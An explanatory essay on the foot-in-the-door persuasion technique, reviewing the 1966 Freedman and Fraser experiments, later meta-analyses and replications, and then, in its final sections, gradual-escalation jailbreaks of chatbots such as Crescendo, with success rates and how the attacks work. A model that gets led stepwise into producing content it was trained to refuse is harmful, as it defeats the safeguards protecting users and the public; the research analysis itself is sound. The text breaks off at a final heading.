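# The foot-in-the-door technique and gradual escalation in conversations with chatbots

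## What the 1966 experiments found and how well the effect has held up

The foot-in-the-door technique is a way of persuading someone by asking for a small favour and, once they agree, asking for a larger one. *Techniques of Social Influence* (Dolinski, 2016) gives the example of a wife who gets her husband to confirm that they will repaint the hallway, then proposes remodelling the bathroom as well. The American psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser named the technique in 1966 and ran the first experiments on it, including a famous one about a road-safety sign.

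Researchers test the technique by comparing two groups of people. One group hears a small first request and later a larger target request, which is the one the requester wants granted. The control group hears only the target request. If the first group agrees to the target request more often than the control group does, the difference is the foot-in-the-door effect. The control group is essential because some people would have agreed to the target request anyway.

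Since 2024, chatbot researchers have borrowed the idea because users can sometimes lead a chatbot in small steps to an answer it would refuse if asked outright. An attack called Crescendo works this way. Some researchers also apply the idea to the reverse case, in which a chatbot leads a person in small steps.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. Before each reply, the model processes the context, which is the conversation so far, including its own replies. Developers also use refusal training, which rewards the model for declining certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon, and for answering ordinary ones. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. The model's earlier replies stay in the context and can affect later ones, so a model that has already complied once resembles a person who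 has already said yes once. How useful this comparison is depends partly on how large and reliable the effect is in people.

### The soap survey

In the first experiment in *Compliance without pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) picked housewives in Palo Alto, California, at random from the telephone directory. A man rang, gave the name of a consumers' group, and asked whether the woman would answer a few questions about the soaps she used at home. If she agreed, he asked them. Three days later he rang again with the target request, which was to let five or six men from his staff into her home for two hours to go through the cupboards and classify every household product they found.

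Women who had answered the soap survey might have been more likely to agree to the second request simply because they knew the caller or had already said yes to him once. Freedman and Fraser therefore added two conditions. In one, the caller asked for the interview but told those who agreed that he was only lining up respondents for later. In the other, he described his organisation and its survey and asked for nothing. Each of these conditions had 36 women, as did the soap survey and the control group.

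After the soap survey, 19 of 36 women (52.8%) agreed to the search of their homes. In the other groups, also of 36 women each, 12 (33.3%) agreed where the caller had asked for the interview but never held it, 10 (27.8%) where he had only introduced himself, and 8 (22.2%) in the control group. Only the survey group's rate was clearly higher than the control group's, so familiarity with the caller explains little of the rise.

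It is harder to tell from these numbers whether doing the task matters more than merely agreeing to it. By a standard chi-square test, if the two conditions were really equal, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as 19 against 12 about one time in ten. The caller also knew which condition each woman was in, so he may unintentionally have been warmer or more persistent with some than with others.

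### The driving sign

The second experiment removed that problem and tested more broadly how similar the two requests have to be. Freedman and Fraser went to every third or fourth house along blocks in several Palo Alto neighbourhoods, and their final analysis covers 112 residents, 105 of them women. The first request took one of four forms. They asked two groups to display a three-inch-square sign in a window of their house or car, and two groups to sign a petition to California's US senators. In each pair, one group's request was about safe driving and the other's was about keeping California beautiful.

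Two weeks later a different person, who did not know what each resident had heard before, came to the door and asked to put up a very large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign in the front garden for a week or more. The sign would have hidden much of the house.

| First request | Agreed to the large sign | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Small sign, safe driving | 19 of 25 | 76.0% |
| Petition, safe driving | 11 of 23 | 47.8% |
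| Small sign, California's beauty | 10 of 21 | 47.6% |
| Petition, California's beauty | 9 of 19 | 47.4% |
| None (control group) | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |

Agreement rose from 17% in the control group to 76% only when the first request, to display a small sign, matched the second in both subject and kind of task. When either or both differed, just under half agreed. Popular accounts of the study tend to leave out these middle results, which are more surprising. A petition about scenery has little to do with a road-safety sign, and a stranger had brought it two weeks before, but agreement after it was still nearly three times that of the control group. Freedman and Fraser took this to suggest that the first request had changed how people saw themselves, an idea psychologists later developed as self-perception.

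The groups were small, however. One different answer would have moved the 47.4% by five points, and only four people in the control group said yes. Freedman and Fraser also randomly assigned whole blocks to conditions instead of individual houses. Neighbours have similar incomes and outlooks, and they talk to each other, so 112 residents on a limited number of blocks provide less information than 112 people assigned individually. Hardly anybody opposes safe driving or pretty scenery, and Freedman and Fraser themselves noted that the result may not carry over to requests that people have reasons to resist.

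### Counting the people who refused

All these percentages include everyone who heard the first request, whether or not they agreed to it, which retellings often miss. In the first experiment, only about two thirds of the women agreed to answer questions about soap, although Dolinski writes that the vast majority did. None of the women who refused went on to agree to the search. *The safe-driving sign study*, a Macmillan Learning blog post that draws on the 1966 paper, points out that the published figures therefore understate agreement among women who had said yes the first time, which would have been about 19 in 24, or close to 80%.

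Comparing that 80% with the control group's 22.2% would be a mistake, because the control group also includes women who would have refused the soap survey. They can't be identified because nobody asked them. Suppose the first request had no effect, and that 8 women in each group of 36 would have let the men in, all of them willing to answer surveys. Counting everyone gives 22% in both groups, which correctly shows no effect. Dropping the 12 refusers from the soap group alone gives 8 in 24, or 33%, against 22%, which is a false effect. Counting the refusers also makes the test stricter, because a third of the women in the soap group never did the small favour, and their refusals pull the average down.

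JoVE, a publisher of science videos, makes this mistake. Its summary compares residents who agreed to the small sign or petition with residents who declined, and mentions no control group. More obliging people would be likelier to agree to both requests, so the first group would agree to the second request more often even if the first request had no effect.

Freedman and Fraser did not report what share of people agreed to the first request in the sign experiment, only that it differed little between conditions. The Macmillan Learning blogger could not find where secondary sources got the claim that nearly everyone agreed, and therefore doubts whether the study illustrates the technique as textbooks define it. The doubt is partly fair, because the experiment varied whether a stranger had asked for something small, and so measured the effect of being asked. It is a plausible inference that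 agreeing to the small request made people more likely to agree to the large one. The first experiment gives this some support, since no one who refused the small request later agreed to the large one.

### The studies that followed

Many later experiments found the effect. In *To comply or not comply* (1975), callers asked people eight survey questions and later asked them to answer thirty more for a different sponsor. 51.9% agreed, compared with 33.3% of a control group. Dolinski describes several similar results from charity work. Patricia Pliner and colleagues (1974) gave residents of a small town stickers about caring for cancer patients, which nobody refused, and the next day those residents gave more to a cancer collection than others did. A telephone study by Jacob Hornik and Tamar Zaig (1991) is closer to an escalating conversation. People were more willing to answer questions on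 matters such as income or pornography when the interviewer had begun with less intrusive personal questions, and the increase was in double digits.

Experiments that find nothing are easier to forget, so a list of successes is a poor guide to the average effect. Estimating the average requires a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments on a common scale. The scale here is the effect size r, a correlation between getting the first request and agreeing to the target request. It runs from -1 to 1. Zero means that the first request made no difference, and a negative value means that it lowered agreement. If the two groups are the same size and half of all participants agree, r equals the difference between the groups' agreement rates. An r of .17 would then mean that 58.5% agreed after a first request and 41.5% agreed without one.

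Three meta-analyses, by Beaman and colleagues (1983), Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), and Fern, Monroe and Avila (1986), produced estimates of the effect from .09 to .17. The 1966 experiments found much larger effects than was typical of later studies. Their counts give about .32 for the soap survey and about .59 for the small driving sign, and even the three middle groups of the sign experiment come out near .33.

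Beaman and colleagues also found that nearly half the studies showed no effect or a reversed one. Small sample sizes explain part of this. An experiment with 36 people in each group, like the soap survey, has only about a 30% chance of detecting a true effect of .17, the top of the range, at the usual statistical threshold. If the true effect were .09, about one in five such experiments would show a reversed effect by chance. But the mixed results might also mean that the technique works under some procedures and backfires under others, which is how the psychologist Jerry Burger interpreted the evidence in a 1999 review.

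Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies*, found an effect of .17 under the most favourable conditions, which they still called small. The technique worked only when the topic was prosocial, meaning that it benefits other people or the public. It also mattered whether the first request came with an incentive, but the length of the delay between requests made no difference. They did not find the larger effect that self-perception theory predicts for a more demanding first request. Fern, Monroe and Avila added that the effect appears whether the same person or two different people make the requests, which fits the design of the driving-sign experiment.

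The prosocial condition narrows the finding considerably, because most of the evidence concerns people asked to help a cause they already half approve of. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* (2022) also varied people's motives. Accepting a blood-donation badge made participants more willing to give time to a donation event when the experimenters had first prompted a wish to help others, but had no significant effect when they had prompted a concern with making a good impression. However, so few people volunteered under the second motive that a real difference might not have shown.

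Field results from public health are mixed. *Evaluation of Four Interventions Using Behavioral Economics Insights to Increase Demand* (2024) describes a South African trial on a messaging app, where men could leave their details to learn more about medical circumcision, which lowers the risk of HIV infection. A sign-up form that used the foot-in-the-door technique drew significantly more submissions than the standard form, while two forms that used other persuasive devices drew fewer. The trial was quasi-experimental, so its groups may have differed in ways other than the form they saw, and men who left their details did not necessarily go on to have the operation.

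### Repeating the original

Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated the 1966 household-products experiment in Poland and Ukraine, in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Agreement in general had also fallen over the decade. They add that no later study has reproduced an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's. The team reports this even though Dolinski's own textbook treats the technique as effective.

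One success in four attempts is a poor result, but it does not show that the effect never existed. People are less likely to grant the target request today. The Macmillan Learning blogger wonders what woman now would let five or six unknown men search her home because of a phone call, and when hardly anyone in either group agrees, a first request can make little difference. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski point out how closely the procedure resembles real life, which presumably makes its results sensitive to changes in how people treat unknown callers. A fairer test would keep the design but use a target request that a third or half of people would grant today.

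A finding of this kind can still hold up after decades. In the related door-in-the-face technique, the requester first asks for something so large that the other person refuses, then makes the smaller target request. Genschow and colleagues (2021), in *Does Social Psychology Persist over Half a Century?*, repeated the original 1975 door-in-the-face experiment on another continent and got similar agreement rates. The average effect of door-in-the-face is no bigger than that of foot-in-the-door. *50 year review of the door in the face message strategy* (2025) puts it at .14 for what people say they will do and .08 for what they go on to do. Freedman and Fraser's percentages also measure what people said they would do, because they count the residents who said yes to the men or to the sign.

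## Why a first yes can lead to a second, and when it backfires

Psychologists most often explain the foot-in-the-door effect with self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem set out in 1967 and 1972. Bem argued that people infer their own attitudes partly from watching what they do, much as they would infer a stranger's. Someone who isn't sure how much she cares about birds may notice that she fills the feeder every morning and conclude that she cares a lot. She would be less likely to conclude this if a neighbour paid her, because the money would explain her behaviour.

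Suppose a student asks a woman to sign a petition about homelessness, and she signs. Nobody has paid or threatened her, so she concludes that she signed because she is someone who helps with this sort of thing. A few days later, somebody calls to ask her to give up an afternoon for a food drive. Agreeing fits her slightly changed picture of herself better than refusing does.

Freedman and Fraser had suggested something similar in 1966. They wrote that a person who agrees to a small request may come to see himself as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". They couldn't test the idea with their data because they had counted who agreed but hadn't measured how people saw themselves. The idea does fit their driving-sign experiment, where a different person made the target request, so residents were hardly agreeing out of politeness to the first visitor.

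### Which first requests work best

Self-perception theory predicts which first requests should have the largest effect, so it can be tested even though nobody can directly observe the inference it describes. Burger (1999) tested several of these predictions in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* by pooling the experiments published up to then.

If people learn about themselves from what they do, carrying out a favour should matter more than promising one. Burger's averages fit this, with an effect of r = .14 when people did the first task and .05 when they only agreed to do it. First tasks that involved people more also worked better, presumably because they gave people more behaviour to draw conclusions from. The 1984 meta-analysis had found no such advantage for more demanding first requests, but a task such as filling in a long form can be demanding without being involving.

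The theory also predicts that people who refuse a first request will conclude that they are not the sort of people who help. In the studies that Burger pooled, 24.4% of people who had refused a large first request agreed to the target request, compared with 37.5% of people in control groups. Some of that gap may have existed before the first request, since people who refuse one request are probably less obliging in general.

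This result doesn't necessarily contradict the door-in-the-face technique, which depends on a refusal. According to *The belief to have fixed or malleable traits and help giving* (Gamian-Wilk and Lachowicz-Tabaczek, 2009), that technique needs the same person to make a smaller request immediately after the refusal. The requester then seems to have made a concession, and the other person feels guilty or obliged to make one in return. A second request isn't a concession if it comes from a stranger or is made days later.

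Payment should weaken the effect by giving people an outside reason for their first yes, and Burger found that it does. Miron Zuckerman, Michele Lazzaro and Diane Waldgeir (1979) asked people by telephone for a five-minute interview on pedestrian safety. Two days later, a different caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of those offered no money for the first interview, 64.3% agreed to the second, compared with 45% of the control group. Of those offered $1.50, only 33.3% agreed. Self-perception explains why payment would cancel the effect but not, by itself, why agreement fell below the control group's. Perhaps the paid participants had come to expect payment.

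Seymour Uranowitz (1975) varied the reason for the request instead of the pay. A man in a supermarket asked women to guard his shopping bag while he looked for either a lost wallet or a lost one-dollar bill. Soon afterwards, each woman saw another person drop a parcel. Of the women who had guarded the bag while he looked for a dollar, 80% pointed out the parcel, compared with 45% of those who had done it for a wallet and 35% of women nobody had asked for help. Almost anyone would help a man find his wallet, so a woman who does so learns little about herself. Nobody made a second request, so pressure from a requester can't explain the difference.

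### Whether self-image really changes

All of this evidence is indirect. A direct test would have to check whether the first request changes how people see themselves, and whether that change predicts who agrees to the target request. Gorassini and Olson (1995) ran two such experiments in *Does Self-Perception Change Explain the Foot-in-the-Door Effect?* Participants rated themselves as more helpful if doing the small favour had won them approval, and as less helpful if they learned that everyone else was doing it too, but neither change predicted who would agree to the target request. Differences that existed before the experiment did predict it. Women considered themselves more helpful than men did and were more likely to agree, so long-standing self-image seems to have mattered more than recent changes in it.

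Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, found evidence that a change in self-image links the first yes to the second. They paid some participants $1 to sign a petition about homelessness and told others that they were helpful people. Two days later, participants received a request to work on a food drive. Paid participants rated themselves as less altruistic than unpaid ones and volunteered less often, while those who had been told they were helpful rated themselves as more altruistic and volunteered more often. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, supported the view that the change in self-image had caused the change in agreement. This is good evidence but not proof, because the experimenters controlled the payment and the praise but could not directly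 control self-image. Either one might also have changed people's mood, which might have affected both their self-ratings and their answers to the request.

*People in a freezer* (Dolinski, 2009) raises a further doubt. Burger and Caldwell's participants rated their own altruism right after signing, and the questionnaire may have prompted them to think about what their signature meant. People outside a laboratory rarely fill in such a questionnaire after doing a favour. Dolinski adds that researchers who measured altruism a day or more later never found a change.

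Dillard (1990), in *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique*, measured attitudes and compliance in different people so that a questionnaire about attitudes couldn't influence anyone's answer to the second request. He asked people to address envelopes for an environmental organisation. One to three weeks later, a different experimenter gave some of them a questionnaire about protecting the environment and asked others to spend several hours building a hiking trail. Those who had agreed to help with the envelopes had more favourable attitudes than the control group, although people who agree to such a request may well have cared more about the environment all along. Dillard concluded that people probably infer something about themselves from the first request, but that a strict version of self-perception theory fails.

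Dolinski's main objection concerns the time between the two requests, which averaged 4.4 days in the experiments covered by the 1983 meta-analysis. The theory seems to assume that nobody asks the participants for anything else during that time. To find out how many requests people normally get, he had 12 students keep a diary for four days. They averaged 9.3 requests a day and granted 76% of them. Another 12 students, who sent a text message after each request for three days, averaged 11.8 a day and granted 62%. At those rates, a person would get between 41 and 52 other requests in 4.4 days and refuse between 10 and 20 of them. If each answer changed people's self-image, Dolinski argues, it would change several times a day, yet research finds that most people's self-image is stable.

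The students counted every request, including strangers asking the time, and few people would draw conclusions about their character from answering that. But nine of the 12 diary keepers were also asked at least once to fill in a questionnaire or survey, the kind of request that many of these experiments use. A better reply is that the control group gets other requests just as often, so these would add noise to both groups and shrink the effect without removing it. But the effect should then get smaller as the delay gets longer, and the 1984 meta-analysis found that the length of the delay made no difference.

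### Other reasons for saying yes or no

Burger treated self-perception as one of several processes that a first request can set off. Another is the wish to be consistent, which gives people a motive to act on what self-perception has led them to believe about themselves. Nancy Eisenberg and colleagues (1987) looked for this motive in children, because earlier research suggested that children under seven can't yet reason from what they did before to what they should do next. They asked children to give up one of six toy coupons for poor children, and a day or two later let them choose between playing and sorting coloured paper for children in hospital. The first request made no difference to five- and six-year-olds, but ten- and eleven-year-olds who had heard it were clearly more willing to sort paper.

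Evidence has weakened for a related theory, cognitive dissonance, which holds that people change their attitudes to escape the discomfort of acting against them. Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *When replication fails*, describe a test of the theory by 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* concludes that the results cast doubt on one of the theory's classic experimental designs.

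Commitment is more specific than consistency. People who have started a task may feel bound to continue it, whatever they think of themselves. With labelling, the requester tells people that they are helpful, so they don't have to infer it themselves.

Conformity can also play a part, since requests often include hints about what other people do. It may even work against self-perception, because hearing that everybody signs a petition makes it easier to sign but also gives people an outside reason for having signed. That would explain why Gorassini and Olson's participants saw themselves as less helpful when everyone else was doing the same favour.

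People who feel pushed may refuse a request just to protect their freedom to choose, which psychologists call reactance. Someone who asks for a bigger favour right after receiving one can seem pushy. Gamian-Wilk and Lachowicz-Tabaczek write that people expect favours to be reciprocal, and that quickly rising demands break that expectation.

### When the same person asks again at once

Resistance should be strongest when the same person makes both requests without a pause and the second is for something different. Burger found 24 studies of this kind. In 12 of them, people who had heard a first request agreed less often than the control group, and the average effect was only r = .05. These results suggest that the technique helps little under these conditions, but they don't establish that it backfires, because a technique with no effect would also give a negative result about half the time.

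Clearer evidence that it can backfire comes from Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*. Participants who agreed to a small request then heard a larger one, either immediately or two days later, and either from the same person or from someone else. In the control group, 27.0% agreed to the larger request. The other four groups gave these results:

| Who made the target request | At once | Two days later |
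|---|---|---|
| The same person | 7.0% | 62.5% |
| A different person | 51.4% | 50.0% |

Self-perception alone can't explain the 7.0%. People in both groups that heard the target request immediately had just agreed to the same small request, so they had the same reason to see themselves as helpful. Only the requester differed, and agreement was more than seven times as high when a new person asked. The experimenters made the larger request only to people who had agreed to the small one. That selection would tend to raise the percentages in the table, so it can't explain the low figure either.

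The table also counts against the idea that self-image simply needs time to change. Robert Cialdini and Karen Ascani (1976) failed to recruit blood donors with the technique, and one suggested reason was that the second request had followed the first too quickly for people to see themselves differently. But about half of Chartrand and colleagues' participants agreed to an immediate second request when it came from a different person. Dolinski got a similar result in 2000, in a street experiment where a young man asked passers-by the way to a street that didn't exist. A hundred metres further on, a young woman asked them to watch her heavy bag for a few minutes. Of those who had tried to help the man, 58% agreed, compared with 34% of the control group. The delay seems to matter mainly when the same person asks twice, perhaps because people's resistance has time to fade.

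### Asking for more of the same

The continued-questions procedure, which is common, is an exception to this pattern. In it, the same person asks, without a pause, for more of the task just done. For example, an interviewer might ask five questions about shopping and then ask whether the respondent would answer another twenty. This requester has all the disadvantages of the person whom only 7.0% obeyed, as would a chatbot that makes one request after another. Yet in Burger's review the procedure raised agreement from 27.9% to 53.3%, an effect (r = .25) well above the average for the technique as a whole.

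Commitment is a plausible explanation. Someone already answering questions may treat the next twenty as part of the same task, and stopping, unlike continuing, requires a decision. Similarly, Gamian-Wilk and Lachowicz-Tabaczek report that an immediate second request from the same person can succeed if it is close to the first in size, form or subject. In *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, Gamian-Wilk (2017) suggests that there are two separate foot-in-the-door strategies with different mechanisms, but still argues that self-image is a cause of the effect.

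Burger's figures need some care, however. He calls his comparisons odds ratios, but they are rate ratios, which divide the share who agree after a first request by the share who agree in the control group. For the continued-questions procedure:

53.28 ÷ 27.86 = 1.91

An odds ratio compares odds, meaning the number of people who agree divided by the number who refuse. The odds were 53.28 ÷ 46.72 = 1.14 after a first request and 27.86 ÷ 72.14 = 0.39 in the control group, so the true odds ratio is about 2.95. A reader who mistook 1.91 for an odds ratio and applied it to the control group's 27.86% would predict that about 42% of people agree after a first request, but 53% did.

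Burger also calculated the percentages by adding up participants across studies, as if they had all taken part in one experiment. This can make the technique appear to work when it has no effect. For example, suppose the first request makes no difference in either of two studies. In one, 60% of each group agrees, with 100 people hearing a first request and 20 in the control group. In the other, 20% of each group agrees, with 20 people hearing a first request and 100 in the control group. Added together, 64 of 120 people agree after a first request and 32 of 120 agree without one, so the technique appears to double agreement.

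A lopsided study by Allen and colleagues (1980) strongly influences the total in Burger's data. Without it, 52.1% of people agree after a first request, compared with 32.0% in the control group. The rate ratio falls from 1.91 to 1.63, and the gap between the groups narrows from 25 percentage points to 20. The effect is still substantial, and much larger than for an immediate request to do something different.

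### People who react in opposite ways

The same procedure can also make some people more likely to agree and others less likely. Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001), in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, used a scale that measures how much people value being consistent. In their first experiment, with 102 students, high scorers overcame the resistance that a quick second request usually produces, provided the experimenters reminded them how helpful they had just been. The second experiment, with 178 students, replicated this result and also found that the same reminder made low scorers less likely to agree than if they had never heard the first request.

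Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, found a similar split between people who have a clear sense of who they are and people who don't. They asked some students to sign a letter to the president about aid for the homeless, then telephoned them a few days later about a food drive. Signing made students with a clear self-concept more likely to help with the food drive and the others less likely. A second experiment with a different charity showed the same pattern, and in a third, students' self-ratings shifted to match it. If a study includes similar numbers of both kinds of people, their reactions can cancel out and leave an average near zero, which may be one reason results with this technique vary so much.

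Another individual difference is harder to reconcile with self-perception. In four studies, Gamian-Wilk and Lachowicz-Tabaczek found that the technique worked better on people who believe personality can change than on people who believe it is fixed. Those who think it is fixed tend to judge others' character quickly, sometimes from a single act. If they judged themselves the same way, as Bem's theory implies, one small favour should have convinced them more easily that they were helpful. Gamian-Wilk and Lachowicz-Tabaczek suggest instead that people who believe they can change enjoy a challenge and see a harder second request as one, while the others worry more about failing at it.

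## Gradual escalation by users against chatbots

In gradual escalation, a user leads a chatbot to a forbidden answer in small steps, each time asking for a little more of what the chatbot has just supplied. This is similar to the continued-questions procedure.

The best-known version is Crescendo. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) tested it on the leading chatbots of the time in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The user opens with a harmless question related to the real goal, then refers back to the model's replies and asks it to extend them, so the user never has to state the goal. Russinovich and colleagues compared this with the foot-in-the-door technique. In *Foot-In-The-Door*, Weng, Jin and colleagues named their own method after the technique, on the theory that small initial commitments lower a model's resistance.

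### What the success rates count

Researchers usually measure jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of attempts or tasks for which a judge, normally another language model, rules that the jailbreak worked. Russinovich and colleagues had GPT-4 play the user and made ten attempts at each of 50 forbidden tasks. With GPT-4 also as the target, 56.2% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded on 49 of the 50 tasks (98%).

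Both figures come from the same conversations. The first measures how likely a single attempt is to work. The second is higher because it measures what a persistent user can get in ten attempts. If each attempt independently had a one-in-five chance of working, at least one of the ten would succeed 89% of the time.

A single attempt also included retries. When the model refused, the program deleted the refused question from the conversation and tried a different one, up to ten times. Nobody can do this to a person, who will remember refusing and may be less likely to agree to anything else.

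These results are now mainly of historical interest. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on the same 159 tasks, allowing at most ten interactions with the model per task and counting a success only when three judges agreed. Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of tasks with GPT-4o and 18.3% with GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure may be partly due to safety filters that OpenAI runs around the model, and GPT-5 is more than a year old.

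The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of model. When allowed more attempts, Weng and colleagues' method succeeded on 86.8% of tasks with GPT-4o according to its own judge, but on only 17.6% when all three judges had to agree.

### Testing a first request directly

To show a foot-in-the-door effect, a study must compare the attack success rate with that of a control group, meaning model runs that get only the target request. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The model called the user a jerk in 19% of control conversations and in 100% of those where the user had first asked for a milder insult.

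The team now describes that study as preliminary. In a larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help with making regulated drugs. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. When the researchers made an easier, related request first, compliance rose from 47% to 83%.

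That is a rate ratio of 1.77, close to the 1.91 that Burger found for the continued-questions procedure in people. The effect size r is about .38, more than twice the highest average for the technique in people. But Meincke and colleagues chose drugs that the models refused only some of the time, which left plenty of room for an effect. The 18,000 conversations in this comparison were also repeated runs of three models on six drugs, so they are much less varied than 18,000 people would be.

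The experiment is good evidence that a first request can raise compliance, but it doesn't explain why. In the team's example, the control group received only the target request. The other runs differed in two ways: the model had already complied once, and its context contained a full answer to a similar question.

Another part of the 2025 study tested the effect of time pressure. The experimenters began some conversations by asking GPT-4o mini whether it could help with an unspecified task, and in the control version they added that there was no hurry. The model agreed to help, but then produced the insult only 13% of the time, compared with 19% when the user asked for it with no introduction. A general promise to help doesn't seem to have made the model more compliant. This is weak evidence against commitment as an explanation, since the remark about time may have affected the result, and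 promises do little to make people more compliant either.

Meincke and colleagues say they don't know why persuasion works on models. They suggest that models learn from human writing that people usually follow through on commitments, and that later training, in which people rate the models' replies, rewards cooperative behaviour. A model could pick up that pattern without the change in self-image that self-perception theory requires.

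### Commitment or context

There are two main explanations of why small steps work. The first, which resembles commitment, is that the model's earlier compliance makes it more likely to comply again. The second is that the preceding text, whoever wrote it, makes the last request look like an ordinary next step. Both predict that escalation will succeed, so to tell them apart, researchers have to keep the model's earlier compliance the same while changing how the last request looks, or keep the text and remove the compliance.

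Russinovich and colleagues ran a small test on LLaMA-2, an openly available model from Meta. One request was for a short history of swearing, the next for a history of one swear word, and the last for a paragraph using "it". The model's refusals tended to begin with "I" and its acceptances with "Sure", so the researchers estimated success from the probability that a reply would begin with "Sure".

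| Requests in the conversation | Estimated success of the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, but the last names the word | Under 1% |

The drop from 99.9% to 17.3% when the first request is missing fits both explanations, because leaving it out removes both an act of compliance and some text. The bottom row distinguishes them better. There, the model had already complied with the same two requests, so if only commitment mattered, the success rate should have stayed about the same. If success depends on the last request looking ordinary, naming the word there should lower the rate, and it did. The word alone can't have caused the refusal, because the model answered the second request, which also contained it.

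Commitment could still play a part, because a person who has agreed to two favours may also balk at a bluntly worded third. The test used only one example on an old model, and it measured the likely first word of a reply rather than the whole reply.

In a follow-up, Russinovich and colleagues gave the model its own answer to the second request one sentence at a time. The likelihood of success generally rose with each added sentence, except after one calling the word controversial. It still reached 100% when they left out the most influential sentence. The amount and content of the text evidently mattered, which is hard to explain if only the model's compliance counts.

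### The same content in one message

Putting a whole conversation into a single message keeps the text but removes the model's compliance. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) did this with successful Crescendo conversations on a small Llama 3 model and a version of it with extra protection, presenting everything before the final reply, including the model's earlier answers, as if the user had written it. The attack generally still worked. This suggests that the model's own agreement isn't essential, because otherwise relabelling its answers as the user's words should have made a large difference.

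They also studied the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text. They trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless exchanges using only these numbers, and it was more than 99% accurate on new single exchanges. Then they had the model process the same harmful final reply with different amounts of the preceding conversation. The classifier generally labelled less of the reply as harmful when more of the conversation was included. It labelled much more of the reply as harmful when a direct request for the harmful content replaced the conversation.

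So the model encoded identical words as more harmless when they came at the end of a gradual conversation, as the context explanation predicts. The results were almost the same when the whole conversation was put in one message. Hiding only the model's earlier answers made a clear difference in some conversations and little in others, so the answers sometimes contribute, perhaps just as text. However, the detailed analysis covered only five conversations, all successful attacks. The classifier was also trained on single exchanges, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been detecting some other difference between those and longer conversations.

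In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) condensed the user's side of successful conversations into single messages, leaving out the model's replies. This raised success by up to 17.5 percentage points compared with the original conversations. That figure overstates the advantage of single messages because it counts the best of three versions of each one. A model may also answer the harmless parts of a long message before the harmful part, so this format doesn't entirely remove the model's own earlier answers.

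In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) found that attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time as single messages and 24.1% of the time when the same content was spread over several. But the messages did not escalate, because each request was disguised with a simple code and then cut into pieces. The averages were similar, but the models differed. With Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when split up and 8.3% only as one message. With GPT-3.5, a third worked only as one message and none only when split up. The study ran each prompt once, so chance may account for some of these differences.

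### Whether the steps have to escalate

If context is what matters, a long conversation about harmless related topics might work as well as one that escalates. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested this in two experiments. The first compared a direct request, the same request repeated with small changes after each refusal, and gradual escalation.

| Model | Direct | Repeated | Escalating |
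|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Asking more times therefore explains little of escalation's success. Li and colleagues also take the result as evidence that the length of the conversation isn't what matters, but repeating a request is a poor way to test this. It fills the context with refusals, which may make another refusal more likely, and it adds no harmless material.

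The second experiment had a better control. Before the target request, the user asked either a series of questions that became steadily more harmful or the same number of mild questions. On two versions of Vicuna, an older open model, the success rate was the same after either series, at 96% for one version and 100% for the other. Escalating questions worked better than mild ones on Llama-3 (82% versus 46%) and Gemma (72% versus 48%).

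Escalation led by only four to ten percentage points on the other three models. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 target requests per model. These gaps would then be only two to five requests and could easily be due to chance.

Mild context was enough for some models, while others were much easier to lead when the questions escalated. This doesn't settle the dispute between commitment and context. An escalating conversation ends with text closer to the target request, which should make that request look more ordinary, but agreeing to a more harmful question might also be a stronger commitment. Order also mattered, as success on the two Vicuna models fell to 24% and 28% when Li and colleagues mixed mild and harmful questions at random. Possibly an early harmful question drew a refusal, which then stayed in the context.

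Escalation also lets the user learn from the model's replies and find wording that works, so part of the user's apparent influence over a chatbot comes from this search rather than from commitment or context. Zhang and colleagues found that differences in how the messages were written explained most of the difference in success between methods. The two methods that adapted each message to the conversation so far did best overall. Freedman and Fraser's callers made the same requests of everyone in a group, so their results don't include this advantage.

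The name "foot-in-the-door" therefore describes the procedure well, and the rise in compliance that Meincke and colleagues measured meets the definition of the effect. There is much less evidence that the usual psychological explanation for the effect applies to models.

### Judging the whole conversation

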